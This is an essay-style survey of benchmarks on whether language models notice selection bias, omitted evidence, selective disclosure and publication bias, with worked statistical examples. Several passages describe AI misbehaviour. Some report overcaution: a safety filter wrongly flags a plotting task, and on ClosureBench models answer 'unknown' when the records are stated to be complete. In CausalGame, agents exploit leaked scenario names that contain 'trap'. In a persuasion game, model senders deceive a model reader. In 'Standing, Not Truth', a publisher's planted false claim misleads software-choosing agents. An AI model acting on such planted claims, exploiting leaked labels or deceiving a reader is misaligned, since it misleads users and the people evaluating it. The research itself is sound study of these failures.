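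Running code helped most on questions without hints. With code, o4-mini scored 56.7% on the easiest questions, slightly below its direct score, and 32.8% on the hardest, nearly double its direct score. Code also raised its score in the confounding and spurious associations category from 41% to 62%. That category score averages results for Simpson's and Berkson's paradoxes, which are quite different from each other.

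| Model | Berkson's, direct | Berkson's, with code | Simpson's, direct | Simpson's, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 32% | 26% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 15% | 18% | 37% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 18% | 30% | 47% |
| Average of all ten models | 11% | 17% | 31% | 41% |

Without code, the nine models other than o4-mini averaged 8% on Berkson's paradox. Writing code raised GPT-4.1's score from 9% to 32% but lowered that of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 7% to 1%. Mistral-7B often wrote programs that failed to run. When Du and colleagues let models correct a failed program once, Mistral-7B's average over all the challenges rose from 8% to 18%, slightly above its average without code.

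Code probably helps more with Simpson's paradox than with Berkson's because analysts routinely split data by a third variable. Splitting by age shows that the drug harms both groups, but the same step creates the false link in Berkson's paradox when the analyst splits the rows by hospitalisation. To choose which columns to split by, a model has to work out that age comes before the treatment and that admission comes after the diseases.

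None of the Berkson files contains a real link between the two diseases, so these scores don't measure false alarms. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test about driving scenes, shows how such one-sided questions can inflate a score. The correct answer to its collider questions is often "no", and models that tend to answer "no" do well on them but fail much of the rest of the test.

### Newer models and surviving drones

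The models tested in CausalPitfalls date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026. Newer models may handle a visible collider better. In *CausalDS* (2026), eleven of twelve recent data-analysis agents scored 100% on realistic collider tasks, but the paper seems to have included only three such tasks.

Causal questions in general remain difficult. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, tested 15 models on simulated scientific datasets. GPT-5.4 answered 95% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 53% of the causal ones, the highest causal score of any model when models had to write their own answers. The stronger models usually identified the right variables. Their remaining mistakes were mostly in choosing an analysis, modelling how the variables were related and drawing a conclusion.

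Of the newer tests, *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the returning bombers. It is a game in which 30 models were each asked to design a drone by dividing armour among its parts. In most scenarios, a model starts with records of earlier drones that survived. It can then send out up to 200 drones in ten batches and see how many return before submitting one final design for a fleet of 1,000. The instructions describe the records as a flight history and do not mention that crashed drones are missing.

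In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that attract the enemy. Storms destroy the antennas of many drones, which then escape detection, so the survivors tend to have damaged antennas. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected and brings about 82% of the drones home. The damage makes it tempting to armour the antenna instead, as the officers in the bomber story wanted to armour the fuselage.

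Chen and colleagues compared scenarios with and without selection bias. When models worked step by step with tools, an average of 63.8% of their drones survived with the bias and 72.5% without it. When models received all the data at once and wrote code to analyse it, the figures were 65.4% and 72.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models working step by step do worse with the bias because early mistakes affect which drones they send out next.

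For the strongest models, selection seems to matter less than those averages suggest. Two of the scenarios have a direct counterpart without selection bias. Across those pairs, nine of the models with the best overall results averaged 70.8% with the bias and 73.9% without it. With only three trials per scenario, each model's figures are noisy, and some models did better with the bias than without it. Even without the bias, the nine models fell short of the best designs, which bring back 80% or more, so most of their shortfall comes from something other than selection.

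A good final design also does not prove that a model noticed the missing drones, because the model could have found it by trial and error. Other language models graded the reports and gave any credit for correctly explaining the causes in only 5–7% of sessions. But this credit was for explaining how antennas or interference affect survival, so a model could point out that the records cover only survivors and still get little credit if it failed to work out what the antenna does.

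In early runs of the game, agents were accidentally able to see the scenarios' internal names, which contained words such as "trap". In trials where an agent repeated the name in its report, survival was on average 18.5 points higher than after Chen and colleagues hid the names. Some names also mentioned the antenna, so the agents learned more than just that something was wrong. Even so, the gain is consistent with CausalPitfalls, where models did much better once someone had pointed to the problem.

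### A drink's name and a grant record

Du and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that produced opposite kinds of error. In the first, models received 200 rows of simulated data about a drink and had to decide whether it was good or bad for health. The drink was called HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and each name appeared once with data showing a benefit and once with data showing harm.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always based their answer on the name, judging HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "beneficial" in all four cases, regardless of the name or the data. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases.

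Two hundred relevant observations should be able to overturn the reasonable expectation that a drink called UltraSugar is unhealthy. With only four cases per model, the experiment shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. It also can't distinguish a model that analysed the data and then relied on the name from one that never analysed the data.

The second experiment used real success rates for men and women applying for research grants in the Netherlands, broken down by discipline. Du and colleagues asked models whether the data showed a bias in favour of men, and every model they tested got this wrong. Some took the difference in the raw percentages as evidence of bias, and others explained it as Simpson's paradox.

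Simpson's paradox would require women to apply more often in the disciplines where grants are hardest to win, but Du and colleagues found that they did not. Individually, some disciplines favoured men and others favoured women, by about as much as chance would produce. Only medical sciences showed a statistically significant difference, but that is weak evidence of bias. If a researcher tests nine unbiased disciplines, there is a 37% chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold.

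The models that blamed Simpson's paradox were wrong, because the data did not contain it. The correct answer was that these figures don't show a bias, which is a narrower claim than saying there is none. One dataset with a leading question isn't enough to estimate how often models raise such false alarms, but it does show that a model can name a well-known paradox without checking whether its conditions hold.

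### Plots that contradict expectations

The drink experiment raises the possibility that models miss problems in data because they report what they expected to find. Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, a data-analysis software company, tested this more thoroughly with a benchmark called bluffbench, described in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025). They secretly altered 11 well-known datasets. In one, on 1970s cars, they subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest value, so that cars with more horsepower appeared to use less fuel. A model then plotted the data and described the result.

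When given the altered plot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that fuel efficiency falls as horsepower rises. That is true of the original data, but the altered plot showed the opposite. Across the altered datasets, the three models were right about a tenth of the time.

Altman and Couch also made new datasets that contradict common sense less sharply. In one, students who studied for 20 to 25 hours a week did far better than everyone else, and exam scores were otherwise almost unrelated to study time. The same models described between 50% and 65% of these plots correctly.

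In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) checked that the models could read plots at all by including a control condition with columns called x and y, names that suggest no particular pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% on the control, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% and GPT-5.2 scored 100%. The researchers also had a second copy of the model describe the plot while ignoring the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. In one case the second copy correctly reported that larger diamonds cost less in the altered data, but the main model still wrote that they cost more.

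The model's accuracy on the common-sense plots rose to 92% when it was asked to write a private note about the visible pattern before answering. This made no difference on the famous datasets, where the expectation was presumably strongest.

These results are out of date. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026), Couch and Altman report that the best score on the altered famous datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.2 in December and 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most of Fable 5's failures occurred because a safety filter wrongly flagged the task as sensitive biology and passed it to an older model. All recent models now score high in the other two conditions.

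Couch and Altman warn that newer models may have read about bluffbench during training or may recognise it as a test. But their follow-up experiment makes memorisation a less likely explanation. They asked models to alter the data, then secretly restored the original pattern. The models reliably pointed out that their change had not shown up in the plot.

### When expectation hides selection, and when it reveals it

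Prior expectation can explain some missed selection effects, but bluffbench tests a different failure, in which a model misdescribes data it has been shown. A model can describe a selected sample, such as the hospital's patients, accurately and still be wrong about the wider population. The rise from 9% to 73% on bluffbench therefore doesn't show that models have become better at noticing selection.

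Whether a model notices a selected sample depends on whether the skewed result looks normal. In the earlier example of 100 firms, the survivors' average return of 8% is unremarkable, so nothing about it would prompt a model to check what happened to the other firms.

The same reliance on prior knowledge can help when the skewed result is surprising. Suppose that one in a hundred pairs of diseases has a real protective link as strong as the one in the hospital data, and that one hospital dataset in five is selected in a way that creates such a link. If both explanations fit the data equally well, selection is 20 times as likely as protection, but a model with no expectations about disease would have no reason to favour selection.

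Background knowledge can also help a model notice a skewed sample. In the file of 2,710 patients, 37% have disease A, compared with 10% of the town. A model that knows roughly how common the disease is could see that these patients are not typical. Telling the model to ignore what it knows and trust the data would remove this check. Altman and Couch reject that remedy on similar grounds, because an analyst needs outside information to interpret a plot and to question whether it is correct. When data conflict with expectations, a good analyst investigates without assuming that either is right.

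Reliance on prior knowledge also makes ordinary data-analysis scores harder to interpret. *DSGym* (2026) reports that when researchers withheld the data files from three existing benchmarks, performance on two of them fell by only 40.5% and 44.4%, so agents could answer many of the questions without any data. A model that answers this way cannot notice how the data were selected, and readers could not tell this from its score.

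### Faults that leave a mark

Posit (2026) released bluffbench2 in July, and its tests are closer to ordinary use. A model works through several routine requests and then makes a plot that contains a realistic fault, such as readings from a stuck sensor or values someone filled in along a straight line. The model earns a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after the user asks what it sees in the plot.

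Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the best score, 16%. Even counting the half points, neither model can have mentioned the fault in more than 32% of cases. Models reliably mention the same faults when the marks on the plot are slightly more obvious, so Posit thinks they mostly fail to see the faults rather than seeing them and not reporting them. Models sometimes added a fitted line without being asked, and they were then much less likely to notice anything wrong.

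Models do far better when told there is something to find. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) planted faults in public datasets and asked six recent models about them directly. For example, a model might be told that some rows have unusual values and asked to identify them. The models answered 83.8% of these questions correctly. The faults differ from those in bluffbench2, and the models could find them by running code instead of looking at a plot, so being told about the faults may explain only part of the difference in performance.

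Jia and colleagues asked each question in technical language and again as a business user might put it. When models had to work out how one variable affects another, they got 51% right with the technical wording and 33% with the business wording. For planted faults, the published totals imply that models did better with the business wording, getting about 87% right compared with 81% for the technical wording. Some of the business questions revealed more of the answer. For example, one asks which column already marks certain records for review.

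Selection is harder to find than most of these faults because it may leave no sign in the data. There is a sign at the stricter hospital, where none of the 1,900 patients is free of both diseases, so a table of A against B would have an empty cell. The hospital that also admits a tenth of the people with neither disease has patients in all four cells. Its data has no stuck sensors or missing values, and looks normal when plotted.

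The same 2,710 rows could also be a random sample from a different town, where A and B really do occur together less often than chance predicts. A warning about selection would then be a false alarm. The model cannot distinguish the two cases by running more code on the rows. It needs some fact about where the rows came from, such as a file name that mentions admissions, or it has to ask the user.

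None of the data tests above pairs identical rows with different descriptions of their source. *CausalT5k* (2026) uses a related design for written cases. It includes selection and survivorship traps, where the model should reject a causal claim, and valid studies, where it should accept one. *CausalVerify* (2026), a test of causal analysis, fixes the data and their setting in advance and does not evaluate data acquisition, so a model could do very well on it without considering who is missing from the data.

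## Can models tell that evidence has been left out?

A written account may give no sign of what its writer left out, just as the hospital's file gives no sign of the people the hospital turned away. How hard the omission is to detect depends largely on what the reader can compare the account with. It is easiest to detect when the reader also has the full version.

### Finding the missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested the easiest case. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes from GitHub. For the poems, the prompt described a student reciting from memory who wanted to know which lines he had missed.

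They scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines the share of deleted lines a model finds with the share of its listed lines that were deleted. Suppose a 100-line poem loses ten lines, and a model lists eight lines as missing, six of them correctly. It found 60% of the deletions and 75% of its list is correct, which gives an F1 of 67%. A model that copied out the whole poem would find every deletion but score only 18%.

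| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

These are poor scores for a task that a simple program could do perfectly. The two versions of each document together averaged only about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Models did far better at finding added text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

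Reasoning before answering raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about 8% on average, and added about 8,000 tokens per question. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were trying to reconstruct the document as they reasoned. Scores also tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing, possibly because a model can copy out consecutive missing lines in one go but must repeatedly stop and restart when the gaps are scattered.

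### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues think the cause may lie in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer handles each piece of text by looking up other relevant pieces, a process called attention. Every piece has a "key" that these lookups can match. The model can find an inserted line directly by its key, but a deleted line leaves no key in the edited copy.

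The deleted line still appears in the original. To identify it, the model has to look for a matching line in the edited copy and recognize that there isn't one. This is awkward for standard attention, which always distributes its full weight across the available text, so a lookup returns something even when nothing matches.

To test the idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the attention explanation, but they also fit others. A marker shows where each gap is, so the model only has to check which line of the original belongs there, which would make the task easier for a person too. The scores of 95% and 96% on number sequences show that attention doesn't make the task impossible. Some of those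 sequences rise or fall in equal steps, so a missing number breaks the pattern.

The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed the same 14 models in June 2026, with models from 2025 at the top. The leading models of 2026 may well score much higher, but nobody seems to have published their results. A model that can run code could also do the whole task with a file-comparison program.

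### When there is nothing to compare

A reader who has the original can find omissions by checking it against the copy, for example by looking for each line of a 100-line poem. Without the original, the reader has to know what a complete account would contain and which omissions would change the conclusion, because every account leaves out nearly everything. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their format, which shows the original and the copy side by side, may overestimate how well models would do in ordinary use.

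Medical notes are an intermediate case, because the full record exists but is worded differently from the note. Some doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers. The lead author works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. The team built 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was sound and the other either left out a fact from the transcript or contained an added or altered fact.

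They tried eight versions of the checker, varying what it checked, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they ran it. A checker that guessed would rate the flawed note below its sound counterpart half the time. The eight versions did so 79–94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission.

In practice a checker sees only one note, with no second version to compare it with, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate matter more. Telling the checker to look for missing information raised both rates, but it helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a specific question about each fact. Fox and colleagues did this both with a series of separate model calls and with a single long prompt.

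| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Complete notes that it flags | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| List facts, then check each, in separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9.1 |
| List facts, then check each, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6.0 |

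A flag from either listing method is real evidence of an omission, although both methods miss most omissions. Fox and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these two methods after the fact, which may make the results look better than they should, but the separate-calls version did about as well on a held-out subset (20.6% against 2.1%). The ordinary checkers were run without reasoning before they answered. A checker from the Gemini family, which could not run without some reasoning, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones, so the weakness varies between models.

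People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, between a quarter and a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives models no source. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions and could strike out wrong entries or add missing ones. They caught 71–86% of the planted wrong entries but restored only 10–15% of the deleted correct ones. The largest model narrowed the gap, but mainly by proposing many additions that didn't belong. To restore a missing word, a model has to produce it from memory instead of just judging a word already on the list.

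The listing method therefore needs a source from which the model can list the facts. A doctor's transcript is one such source, but a user who uploads the returns of surviving funds gives the model no list of the funds that closed. The model would have to use general knowledge to come up with its own questions, such as how many funds there were at the start.

### What a missing record means

Suppose a staff directory has no entry for someone called Smith. If the directory is complete, Smith doesn't work there. But if it lists only people who agreed to appear, you can't tell from the directory whether Smith works there.

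*ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models use what the prompt tells them about how complete a source is. It keeps the records the same and changes only the stated rule about what a missing record means, so the correct answer switches between "false" and "unknown". This is close to pairing identical evidence with different selection mechanisms. Overall accuracy can mislead because the control questions have the same answer under every rule. A program that always reads a missing record the same way answers 70% of all the questions correctly but gets none of the switches right.

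Several models answered the control questions correctly but made mistakes when the rule changed. They had particular trouble when only some kinds of record were complete, and tended to answer "unknown" even when the prompt stated that the relevant records were complete. When a model had to act on its answer, it could end up asking for more information about a request it should have refused.

Models make the opposite mistake on other tests. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models declined to answer only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. A model could recognise in its reasoning that a question was incomplete and still give a definite answer. Teaching models to be more cautious in general would reduce this mistake but make the ClosureBench error worse.

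### True headlines that mislead

In the tests so far, the omission doesn't have to mislead. A poem with a missing line is incomplete, but it doesn't lead the reader to a false conclusion. A news headline and photograph, however, can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of the story.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, built a benchmark of 6,000 such previews, half of them misleading. In one example, the preview presents a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article stresses public concern that heavy-handed operations were affecting ordinary immigrants. To label each item, a model first wrote down what a reader would gather from the preview alone, then from the full article. The model labelled the preview misleading if the preview left out something that substantially changed the nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone.

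Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the items separately, and Li and colleagues kept only the items they labelled the same way. Human annotators who checked the test set agreed with more than 94% of the labels. Requiring the models to agree makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to judge.

The tested models saw both the article and the preview. The results below are hit rates and false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures.

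| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Sound previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-VL-11B | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard, an 8B model trained for the task | 88% | 16% |

Llama3-VL-11B flagged sound previews as often as misleading ones, so its warnings were useless. With reasoning, the small Qwen model caught many more misleading previews, but its false alarms rose more than sixfold. The large Qwen model raised more false alarms with reasoning and caught no more misleading previews. Li and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model treats small, harmless differences between preview and article as signs of deception.

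Their own system, OMGuard, has the same overall accuracy as the large Qwen model, 86%, but it would miss half as many misleading previews and give more false warnings. If one preview in 20 on a real news feed were misleading, 22% of OMGuard's warnings would be right, compared with half of the large model's.

This benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would flag a possible omission if it saw only the preview, as someone scrolling through a feed does. The article itself may also leave out the crucial fact, in which case comparing the preview with it wouldn't reveal the omission.

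*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) deals with that problem by looking for other reports on the same event. The system retrieves news articles from the preceding days, and a language model compares each one with every sentence of the suspect article and notes any facts the sentence lacks. A separate classifier then uses these facts to judge whether the article is misinformation. In the paper's example, an article describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports add that only two officers were on duty and that the crowd had tried to storm government buildings.

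The system beat the best earlier method that accounts for omissions by 2.56 F1 points in English and 2.84 in Chinese. These gains are modest, and they don't measure how many misleading omissions the system caught, because the labels cover misinformation in general, including fabrication. The method also fails if every available report leaves out the same fact.

### Why silence can give a seller away

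A reader with no other source can still learn something from an omission if they know that the sender had a motive. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under certain conditions an interested party will disclose everything. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) both start from this result and study when it fails.

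Suppose a laboratory scores every product from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely, and gives the seller a certificate showing the score. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given what they have seen.

If buyers inferred nothing from a seller not showing a certificate, they would pay 5.5 for the product. Every seller with a 6 or above would then do better by showing their certificate, so the undisclosed products would be those scoring 1 to 5, which are worth 3 on average. Once buyers realise this, they pay only 3, and sellers with a 4 or 5 show their certificates too. The remaining products score 1 to 3 and are worth 2 on average, so the seller with a 3 discloses. That leaves products scoring 1 or 2, worth 1.5 on average, and the seller with a 2 discloses. In the end, buyers correctly assume that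 any undisclosed product scores 1.

Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't require honest sellers, but it requires buyers sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news. If buyers keep paying 5.5 for silence, sellers with scores of 1 to 5 will keep quiet and collect, on average, 2.5 more than their products are worth. A model that takes the evidence it is shown at face value would make the same mistake as these buyers.

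### When nobody knows how much there was to show

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it stops if the seller might have no evidence. Suppose half of the products were never tested, their sellers don't know the score either, and a seller cannot prove that no test took place. A seller might then be silent because the product was never tested, rather than because it scored badly.

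In this version, sellers whose products score 5 or above disclose the score. Those with a 4 or below stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart from sellers whose products are untested. For every 100 products, 50 are untested and worth 5.5 on average, and 20 are tested products scoring 1 to 4, worth 2.5 on average. A silent product is therefore worth (50 × 5.5 + 20 × 2.5)/70 = 4.64 on average. A seller with a 4 gains by hiding the score and a seller with a 5 would lose, so no seller has a reason to change. Buyers pay the right price on average, but they pay 4.64 for a product that scores 1, and sellers of untested products receive less than the 5.5 their products are worth on average.

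Gao extends this to senders with large datasets, who can drop individual results. Suppose a company tries a drug on 200 patients and cures half of them. If it reports only the 100 successes, nobody will believe it. But it can drop 75 of the failures and present 125 patients with an 80% cure rate, which looks exactly like the complete results of a smaller trial of a better drug. A few unfavourable results therefore don't prove that a report is complete.

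The trick works only if the reader doesn't know there were 200 patients. Gao shows that senders can get away with more imitation when readers are less certain how much data the sender has, and that imitation disappears as this uncertainty goes to zero. The reader who saw six heads could allow for the hidden tails because he knew there had been ten flips, but someone reading published studies often doesn't know how many others were run.

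Jiang's example is a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The manager can choose where the published record begins but can't leave out any weeks after that. Investors don't know when trading started, so however long the record is, there may have been a bad stretch before it. Jiang finds that the manager will sometimes include early losses he could have cut, because always starting the record at the most flattering point would arouse suspicion.

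### Models as readers

The ideal reader in economic theory draws all these inferences, but a language model may not. The most relevant experiments each test a different part of this ability.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play both sender and reader. In one game, a professor writes recommendation letters to a company for students, a third of whom are strong. The company gains a point for each strong student it hires and loses one for each weak student, while the professor gains a point for every hire. The professor commits to a policy for writing the letters, and the company knows that policy.

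If the professor recommends only strong students, a third of the students get jobs. He can get more of them hired by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. Half of the students he recommends are then strong, so the company breaks even by hiring them. If it hires when it would break even, two-thirds of the students get jobs. The company can't do better by ignoring his letters, even though it knows that he recommends half of the weak students.

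Li, Lin and colleagues repeatedly revised both models' instructions based on their scores. The models came close to the theoretical solution in this game and in two others, about a prosecutor and about police patrols. When the researchers fixed the sender's policy, the reader learned the best response in all three games. In a repeated version where the reader could see past rounds, it retaliated when the sender deceived it too often, and the sender settled on a fairly low rate of deception.

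A model can therefore learn to interpret a biased sender's messages sensibly when its prompt includes the sender's policy and it has many rounds to improve. A user who pastes in a one-sided report provides neither the policy nor the repeated rounds. The senders in these games could also falsely describe a weak student as strong, not just leave information out.

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) is closer to ordinary use. Triedman and Shmatikov asked models neutrally worded questions about contentious issues in American life and gave them arguments written by people. The arguments all favoured one side, favoured one side by three to one, or were balanced. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four others answered questions on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

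Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues when it had no arguments to read. It supported removal every time when it read only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against. But over a third of the models' starting positions were at least 95% to one side, and each of the five models tested on every issue held some positions that one-sided arguments didn't shift.

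Moving towards a one-sided set of arguments can be reasonable, because the questions have no agreed answer, an argument may contain something new to the model, and the prompts didn't explain how the arguments were chosen. The response to a single opposing argument is better evidence of whether a model allowed for missing arguments. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health-insurance law, every time it saw only arguments against the law. With one argument in favour among three against, it did so 6.7% of the time. Anyone who has heard of the law knows that it has defenders, so a reader who had allowed for their missing arguments shouldn't change their verdict this much after seeing one, unless it was unusually good. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved them by more than 50 percentage points.

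In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tried to fix this by telling the model who was speaking. They tested agents that choose software for a user. Each agent compared two packages, and the publisher of one had added a false statement about the other, for example that it was no longer maintained. The statement contained no instruction to the agent and broke no security rule.

With no defence in place, the agent picked the package with the false statement in all 72 test cases. Louck and colleagues then rewrote every description to attribute it explicitly to its publisher. The agent still picked the same package all 72 times. It repeated the attribution in its answer and then reasoned as though the claim were established.

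If a publisher would criticize a competitor whether or not the criticism was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent had the fact it needed to work this out but didn't use it. Stronger labelling helped, and with the best version only 4.2% of attacks still worked, but it disrupted more honest choices than deleting the offending sentence did. In a version of the test where the agent had to request the installation, GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong package, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 60% of cases.

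The claims in that experiment were false, so it doesn't show how models treat true statements selected by an interested party. The persuasion games and the one-sided arguments also aren't disclosure games of the kind Grossman and Milgrom studied, in which the reader has to interpret what a sender chose not to prove.

The certificate example could serve as a direct test. A model would estimate the score of a product shown without a certificate. The answer should be 1 if every seller has a certificate, 4.64 if half of them do, and 5.5 if the law forbids sellers to show one. A model that always answered 5.5 would be ignoring the seller's choice, while one that always answered 1 would be assuming that every seller who shows no certificate is hiding a bad score, including sellers who have no certificate to show.

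## Do models allow for publication bias when they weigh scientific studies?

Publication bias can mislead readers in the same way that a seller misleads buyers by showing only good certificates, even if nobody intends it. Researchers often don't write up studies that find no effect, and journals often prefer studies that do find one. Published papers rarely mention the missing studies.

### How far off the published average can be

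Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams each try it on about 50 people, with a comparison group of the same size. Each team's estimate then has a standard error of about 0.2, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. By the usual convention, a positive estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.39 here. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect is

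0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / [1 − Φ(0.96)] = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.252/0.169 = 0.50

The 0.96 is the distance from the true effect to the cut-off, in standard errors. φ is the height of the bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it, which is the share of studies that get published (about 17%). The combined estimate from the published studies is two and a half times the true effect, and adding more of them only makes this wrong estimate look more precise.

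If the treatment did nothing, only 2.5% of the studies would come out significant and positive, but their estimated effects would still average 0.47. Readers can therefore barely tell a small effect from none by the published average. They could tell easily from the number of unpublished studies, which is about five for every published one if the effect is small and 39 if there is none, but they seldom know that number.

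The selection factor from the coin example applies here too. An estimate of 0.5 is 7.4 times as probable if the true effect is 0.2 as if it is zero, and 7.4 is the right likelihood ratio for a reader who knows that only one team ran the study. If many teams ran it and the reader sees one of the significant results, the selection factor is 0.025/0.169, or 0.15, and the ratio drops to 1.1.

Larger studies suffer much less, because a real effect of 0.2 usually reaches significance in them anyway:

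| People per group | Standard error | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |

Real journals are less strict than this, but the filter can be strong. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format in which the journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt. Much of the filtering also happens before researchers submit anything to a journal. Another study that Lee cites found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments.

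### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Readers can use the pattern in the table to look for publication bias. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the largest studies at the top. Without selection, the small studies at the bottom scatter widely on both sides of the average, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results stay unpublished, one of the funnel's lower corners has few or no points.

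Egger's test measures this by fitting a line relating the estimates to their standard errors and checking whether the slope differs from zero. In the table, the average estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.50 as the standard error grows, so with enough studies the test would detect the asymmetry.

A lopsided funnel can also have causes other than publication bias. Small trials may recruit patients who have more to gain from a treatment, while large ones recruit from the general population. The small trials would then find larger effects even if every trial were published. *Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) points out that this ambiguity lets researchers easily dismiss concerns about publication bias.

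The test can also miss severe bias. If every study in the worked example has 50 people per group, the standard errors are all the same and there is no slope to measure, even though the published average is far too high. In a less extreme case, Bartoš and Schimmack simulated 300 studies of varying size with an average effect of 0.30, then discarded half of those that were negative or not significant. The remaining 182 had an average effect of 0.36, but Egger's test found no significant asymmetry (p = 0.21).

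They also recommend dividing each estimate by its standard error and plotting how often each value occurs. If researchers suppress non-significant results, the count drops suddenly just below 1.96, and differences between small and large trials are unlikely to produce such a sharp break. They applied this to a published analysis of 37 trials on whether comparing people with their peers changes their behaviour. The original team had found an effect of 0.17 and judged publication bias unlikely, partly because Egger's test gave p = 0.64. The plot showed too few negative results, and a method that corrects for this estimated the effect at about zero.

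Besides knowing the name of a test for publication bias, a model that allowed for the bias would have to consider how many studies might be missing, check whether small studies report larger effects, and be cautious when a test shows no bias.

### What early models found convincing

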